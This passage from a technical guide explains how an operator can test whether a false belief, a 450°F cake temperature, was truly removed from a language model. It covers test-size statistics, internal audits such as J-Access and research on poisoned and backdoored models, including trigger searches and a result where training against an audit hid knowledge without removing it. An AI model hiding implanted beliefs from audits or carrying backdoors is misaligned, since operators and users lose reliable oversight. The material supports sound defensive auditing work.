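The operator can check whether the repair caused damage elsewhere by asking the model the same questions before and after it. Graders should read complete answers, because multiple-choice and word-by-word scores can both be misleading.

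Operators are most likely to skip the last row of the table. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on keeping knowledge in models or removing it. They argue that testing a model only in its present state misses knowledge that a small change to the weights would bring back. So far, only certified unlearning offers mathematical guarantees against such a return, by limiting how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Operators using other methods have to change the weights and test again.

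The operator should repeat the test plan after every update, including a new system prompt, a rebuilt document store or a change in numerical precision. Between updates, the operator can ask a small set of questions daily. If the falsehood comes back in 5% of relevant answers, 60 independent questions have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. When a failed question has guided a further repair, someone has to write a replacement, because the repair team has seen the original.

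### How many questions are enough

Suppose the model fails on a share $p$ of the relevant prompts. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Prompts, all passed | Highest failure rate still allowed | Wrong answers in a million relevant queries |
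|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

An operator who sees no failures in 300 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 wrong answers in a million. Small tests are likely to miss rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through a set of 313 prompts without any failures 73.1% of the time.

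One failure in 300 prompts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the operator would need 473 prompts with at most one failure. The operator would have to choose that number before starting, because adding prompts until the result looks good makes the limit meaningless.

Trying many repairs also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1% gets through a test of 300 prompts without a failure about 5% of the time. If an operator tries ten repairs that each leave this failure rate, and uses new prompts for each test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The chance is probably higher if the operator reuses the same prompts, because the team starts to fit its repairs to them. The operator should therefore test the repair that finally passes on another set of prompts that played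 no part in choosing it.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 baking situations, each worded ten ways. If a model that fails on one wording always fails on the other nine, the operator has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the limit is 9.5%. If failing on one wording only makes failure on the others more likely, the limit is between 1% and 9.5%.

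Putting a single prompt to the model 300 times measures only how often the randomness in its answers produces the error on that prompt. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies this kind of rate. In its tests, 2,000 answers per model typically contained no failure, so they couldn't show whether further training had made failures rarer. The paper proposes measuring how often the failure happens under conditions that make it common, and using that to estimate how often it happens under ordinary conditions. For the cake model, the condition might be a customer who keeps insisting on 450°F. The estimate would be only as accurate as the assumed relationship between the error rate with insistent customers and the rate with ordinary ones.

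A test that finds no failures doesn't show that failures have stopped. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard exact method then gives a lower limit of zero for the failure rate, and that getting a limit above zero requires an extremely large sample if the true rate is small. If a test of 300 prompts finds no failures, it can't distinguish a perfect repair from one that fails once in 10,000 queries.

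### Prompts unlike the test questions

All these limits apply only to the kinds of prompt in the test. If the test represents a share $s$ of real queries and gives a limit of $u$ for them, the failure rate over all queries could be as high as

$$s\,u + (1 - s).$$

Suppose 2% of real queries are of a kind that nobody tested. If 300 test queries from the other 98% all get correct answers, the upper limit on the overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02, or almost 3%. The 0.01 is the limit for the tested kinds, and the 0.02 assumes that every query of the untested kind gets a wrong answer.

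This worst case assumes that the model fails on every untested query, which is unlikely, but failures do tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures follow systematic patterns, and used an algorithm that learns where they are common and samples more heavily there. For a repaired cake model, failures are likely to cluster in requests that involve computer code, temperatures in Celsius, other languages, pasted notes that contain the old figure, or long conversations. Three hundred randomly chosen requests might include only two or three of each kind.

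It is better to test each of these groups separately. The operator can then estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real queries. Without the weights, a test full of difficult cases would make the repair look worse than it is.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the much larger number of queries a model receives in use. Its method accounts for more queries but not for different kinds of queries. The paper suggests building tests from past queries or running a small trial with real users. Past queries would be a poor guide if the bakery chain had just connected its assistant to customers' ovens, because none of those queries would ask for oven commands.

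### Looking for the belief inside the model

Asking a model questions can't rule out that a belief is only suppressed, so internal audits look for the belief in the model's activations. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced an audit called J-Access and applied it to 398 publicly released models. Each model had learned about the invented authors in TOFU and then undergone one of eight unlearning methods meant to make it forget a tenth of them.

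The audit asks questions that concern a forgotten author without containing the target words, mainly the author's name. It keeps only the questions on which the model doesn't produce any of those words, since an ordinary test would catch the others. It then reads the middle and later layers with the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger also used. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

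$$z = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at that layer affects a later layer $T$, averaged over ordinary text. $\text{Norm}$ and $W_U$ are the model's own final steps for turning activations into token scores. In the audit, a target word counts as accessible if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions examined.

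Let $A$ be the share of questions with an accessible target word. The score is

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the original model is the one before unlearning, and the clean model never learned about the forgotten authors. All three shares come from the same questions. A score of 0 means that the target words are no more accessible than in the clean model, and 1 means that unlearning made no difference. If the shares were 45% for the unlearned model, 10% for the clean one and 60% for the original, the score would be 35/50, or 0.70.

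The table shows the results for four of the eight methods and for all the models together.

| Unlearning method | Models with more access than the clean model | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 85% | 0.62 |
| RMU | 83% | 0.88 |
| Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

The median model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the clean model, and 73% of all models were significantly above the clean level even after a correction for the number of tests. Many had passed the usual tests of forgetting. The lens did not show the same signal for similar authors that the models had never learned about. Its scores largely agreed with those of a separate audit based on activation patching. The correlation was −0.72, which is negative because that audit gives higher scores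 for deeper removal.

### What the score could predict

A trace inside the model matters to an operator mainly if it makes the belief more likely to return. Song and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some of the unlearned models on data about a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They did the same with the clean model and subtracted its gains from those of the unlearned models.

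Models with higher J-Access scores recovered more of the forgotten material (correlation 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (correlation −0.70). The first correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers compared only models that had used the same method. It reached 0.71 when they counted words from the answers about an author as well as the author's name. But it was only 0.18 among models that had already passed the standard test of forgetting, which are the models an operator would consider using.

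The J-Access score could not predict which facts would return. It ranked a fact that later returned above one that didn't between 50.4% and 55.5% of the time, depending on the version, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking facts by the probability that the model assigned to the right answer before the fine-tuning did slightly better, at 58.2%. One explanation is that unlearning mostly blocks a pathway that many facts share, and that the details of the later training that reopens it determine which facts come back.

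This limits how much someone repairing a single belief can learn from J-Access. It might show that a repair is shallow overall, but it can't prove that this model won't return to the 450°F figure.

The researchers then tried to use the score as a training target. They added a penalty for accessible target words to the unlearning procedure and ran each setting with three random seeds.

| Strength of the penalty | J-Access | Removal according to activation patching | Material recovered after relearning |
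|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The training improved the audit score but made the repair worse. The measure based on activation patching hardly changed, which shows that the training had hidden the knowledge from the lens without removing it. By comparison, versions of gradient ascent with a retain set that scored 0.97 on that measure recovered only 2.5% of the material. Even without a formal penalty, the same thing could happen if a team kept adjusting its repair until an audit passed. The repair team should therefore not have access to at least one audit, just as it should not have access to the held-out questions.

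An operator could adapt J-Access to the cake model by asking about baking without giving a temperature and looking for "450" in the middle layers. Some access to "450" would be harmless, because pizza does bake at 450°F, so the operator would need to compare the result with a clean model's. The operator should also check that "350" is accessible. Song and colleagues studied invented authors, for whom there was no true answer to restore.

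### Other internal audits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. They ask how much each set of activations reveals about whether a text belonged to the forget set. If $Y$ is the label "in the forget set" or "not in it", $B$ stands for the activations before unlearning and $U$ for those afterwards, then

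$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{removed}} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{new}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

$I$ measures information in bits. The shared part is the information about the label that both versions of the model contain, which the researchers call residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier on each version's activations and require the two classifiers to make the same predictions.

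In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after unlearning with gradient ascent, 0.26 with NPO and 0.08 with RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Across three model families, residual knowledge correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks that recover forgotten material. Because the method estimates the minimum amount of knowledge left, a high figure is good evidence that some remains, but a low figure doesn't prove that it was all removed.

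However, the audit shows whether a model still distinguishes the false documents from other text, not whether it still holds the false belief. A counter-trained cake model could recognise the style of the false recipes and still give the right temperature every time.

RMU did best in this audit, but its median J-Access score was worse than NPO's. The two studies used different models and settings and measured different information. Xiao and colleagues found that further training almost completely undid RMU, which supports the J-Access result. An operator who had run only the information audit could easily have chosen the wrong method.

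*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture with ten clean, retrained classifiers instead of one, which shows how much clean models differ by chance. On pictures of the forgotten class, the similarity between two retrained classifiers' activations was typically between 0.78 and 0.84. A classifier unlearned with Selective Synaptic Dampening scored 0.60 against the retrained classifiers, although it no longer recognised any of those pictures. It also relearned the class from five examples in 25–35 passes, while the retrained classifiers that managed it needed 44–48.

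The researchers treat a score outside the range as evidence that the model differs from a retrained one, but they don't treat a score inside it as proof that the model has forgotten. The test also suits unlearning better than counter-training. A model that has just been trained on thousands of pages about baking at 350°F should differ from one that never needed correcting, so it could score outside the range even if the repair worked.

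Information can also remain readable inside a model without affecting its answers. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) studied image classifiers that had learned to identify birds partly by whether the background was land or water. After various treatments meant to stop this, a simple classifier could still read the background from the activations about as well as before. They then amplified what remained of the association and let the original model make its prediction. Some of the treated models went back to judging by the background, while others largely ignored it. A cake model might likewise retain the information that some texts recommend 450°F. That is harmless if the model doesn't use it, so an operator who finds this information should run more decision tests before declaring the repair a failure.

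### Testing without a clean model

J-Access, the range of retrained models and the relearning test all need a clean model, which most operators don't have. Operators can still check the repaired model's answer against a cookbook, but without a clean model it is much harder to tell whether a trace of the falsehood, or its quick return, is unusual. Several substitutes for a clean model help a little.

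| Substitute | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier saved version of the model | How the model behaved before a known batch of bad training data | It may already contain the falsehood, and it lacks everything the model has learned since |
| The model just before the repair | How much the repair changed | A large change may still be the wrong change |
| Another developer's model | What answer different training produced | It may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages |
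| Similar facts that nobody falsified | How often the repaired model makes this kind of mistake anyway | The model may have known those facts better or worse from the start |
| A rehearsal on a copy of the model | Whether this kind of repair can remove this kind of belief | A belief implanted on purpose may differ from one learned in pretraining |

The rehearsal is probably the most informative. The operator picks a comparable fact that the model gets right, such as the temperature for roasting a chicken, trains a copy to believe a false version of it, and then repairs the copy using the same method as for the cake belief. The model from before the rehearsal serves as the clean reference for the chicken fact, so the operator can run every test in the plan, including relearning. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, the false documents would cost well under $100. If the repair fails on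 the chicken fact, there is little reason to trust it on the cake belief. Even if it succeeds, the cake belief might be harder to remove, especially if it appeared in many places over a long pretraining run.

### Searching for beliefs nobody has reported

Tests about cakes can't reveal whether the same bad data also taught the model something false about bread. If the model's original version, from before fine-tuning, is available, comparing the two versions can show which other subjects to test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts, which didn't need to concern the subject of the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. The researchers translated this average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered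 everyday requests. For a model trained on the false cake documents, the words included "culinary", and the model answered requests unrelated to food with text about baking.

The team tested this on 33 models, 20 of them with implanted false facts. A language model acting as an investigator identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases when it had these readings and could send the models five prompts. An investigator with 50 prompts and no readings did so in 39%. Even the investigator with readings got most of the finer details right in only 30% of cases.

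Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data largely removed these traces, and ordinary training as an assistant left few or none. This method would presumably miss a falsehood scattered through pretraining. The method also can't confirm a repair, because counter-training on thousands of true documents about cakes would leave a trace about baking too.

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test what an investigator can find with only the weights and a suspected behaviour. The best method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and recorded which ones set off the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. The researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, so a real search could do worse. Three methods that used the model's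 gradients to construct a trigger never found it.

One group of models had no trigger word and spoke badly of a particular person whenever that person came up. A false belief about baking is similar, since any question about baking can bring it out. Searching for trigger words doesn't help in these cases, so the investigator has to suspect the subject first. Some poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also changed by up to 10 percentage points. Such a change could be a warning sign, but the researchers measured it against a matched clean model, which their investigator isn't supposed to have.

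### Evidence for people outside the company

So far the operator has been checking their own work. Customers, regulators and people named in a false claim may want evidence too. In November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, proposed that a provider should be able to demonstrate that it has unlearned what a user asked it to delete. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the provider calculates

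$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right],$$

which is large if the unlearned model finds the answer much less probable than the original did. The evidence consists of showing that $G$ is high for the deleted material and low for everything else.

Several of the eleven unlearning methods the researchers tested left no clear difference, so they train the difference in, aiming for a $G$ of at least 6 on the deleted material, which makes its tokens about 400 times less probable on average. This would also make it easier for outsiders to find out what somebody had asked to delete. To prevent that, the original model drafts every answer, and the system rejects any draft with a high $G$ and tries again without using the rejected draft's main words. On a set of invented authors, the provider could then tell deleted from retained material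 almost perfectly. On news articles, the system's score for the knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

This is weak evidence that a repair worked. Only the provider has both models, so outsiders have to trust its figures unless an independent auditor gets access to both. The provider has also trained the model to produce the number it reports, and J-Access became misleading under that kind of pressure. The original model still drafts the answers, and its weights still contain the deleted material. For a false belief, a high $G$ on "450°F" would show that the figure had become less probable, but not that 350°F had replaced it.

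### What a customer can establish

The bakery chain from earlier sections can run the first two parts of the test plan and most of the third on its own. It can ask the assistant real customer questions, check recipes and oven code against a cookbook, and calculate the highest failure rate consistent with its results. Because it tests the complete product, with its own system prompt and document store, the result applies directly to what its customers see.

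The chain can also run the questions with its own correction and documents switched off. If the model still says 350°F, either the provider has changed something or the model never held the false belief on those questions. The chain can't tell whether the provider repaired the weights, added a hidden instruction or is screening the answers. It also can't find out what answers other customers get, or whether 450°F is still in the weights.

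A customer who has access to an earlier version of the model can compare the two versions. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes an audit that uses only the outputs of a base model and its fine-tuned version. It looks for poisoning that makes a model insert a particular word or sentence whenever it performs one kind of task. The audit first ranks 141 kinds of task by how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens are enough for this step. For the top three kinds of task, it collects 90 answers from each model and searches for phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

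In the main experiment, 53 of the 108 poisoned models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, and the audit identified the right task for 45 of them. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It found at most two of 12 poisoned models, instead of eight, when the fine-tuning covered more kinds of task. When the poisoned task wasn't on the list, it classified 100 of the 108 models as clean.

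The audit would probably miss the cake belief. It failed on some models that inserted the word "birds" into poems, because the base model also used that word. Similarly, both versions of a baking assistant would write "450°F" in some recipes, so the figure wouldn't stand out. The chain would do better to compare the two versions' answers to the questions it has already written about cakes.

A customer can't test the repair's durability unless the service offers fine-tuning, and even then would have no clean model for comparison. It can ask how the provider made the repair, whether the repair survived a relearning test, at what precision the provider runs the model, and whether it will announce updates. If the service lets customers stay on one model version, the chain should do so and run the full set of questions before moving to a new one. Otherwise, the chain may learn of a change only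 through its 60 daily questions.
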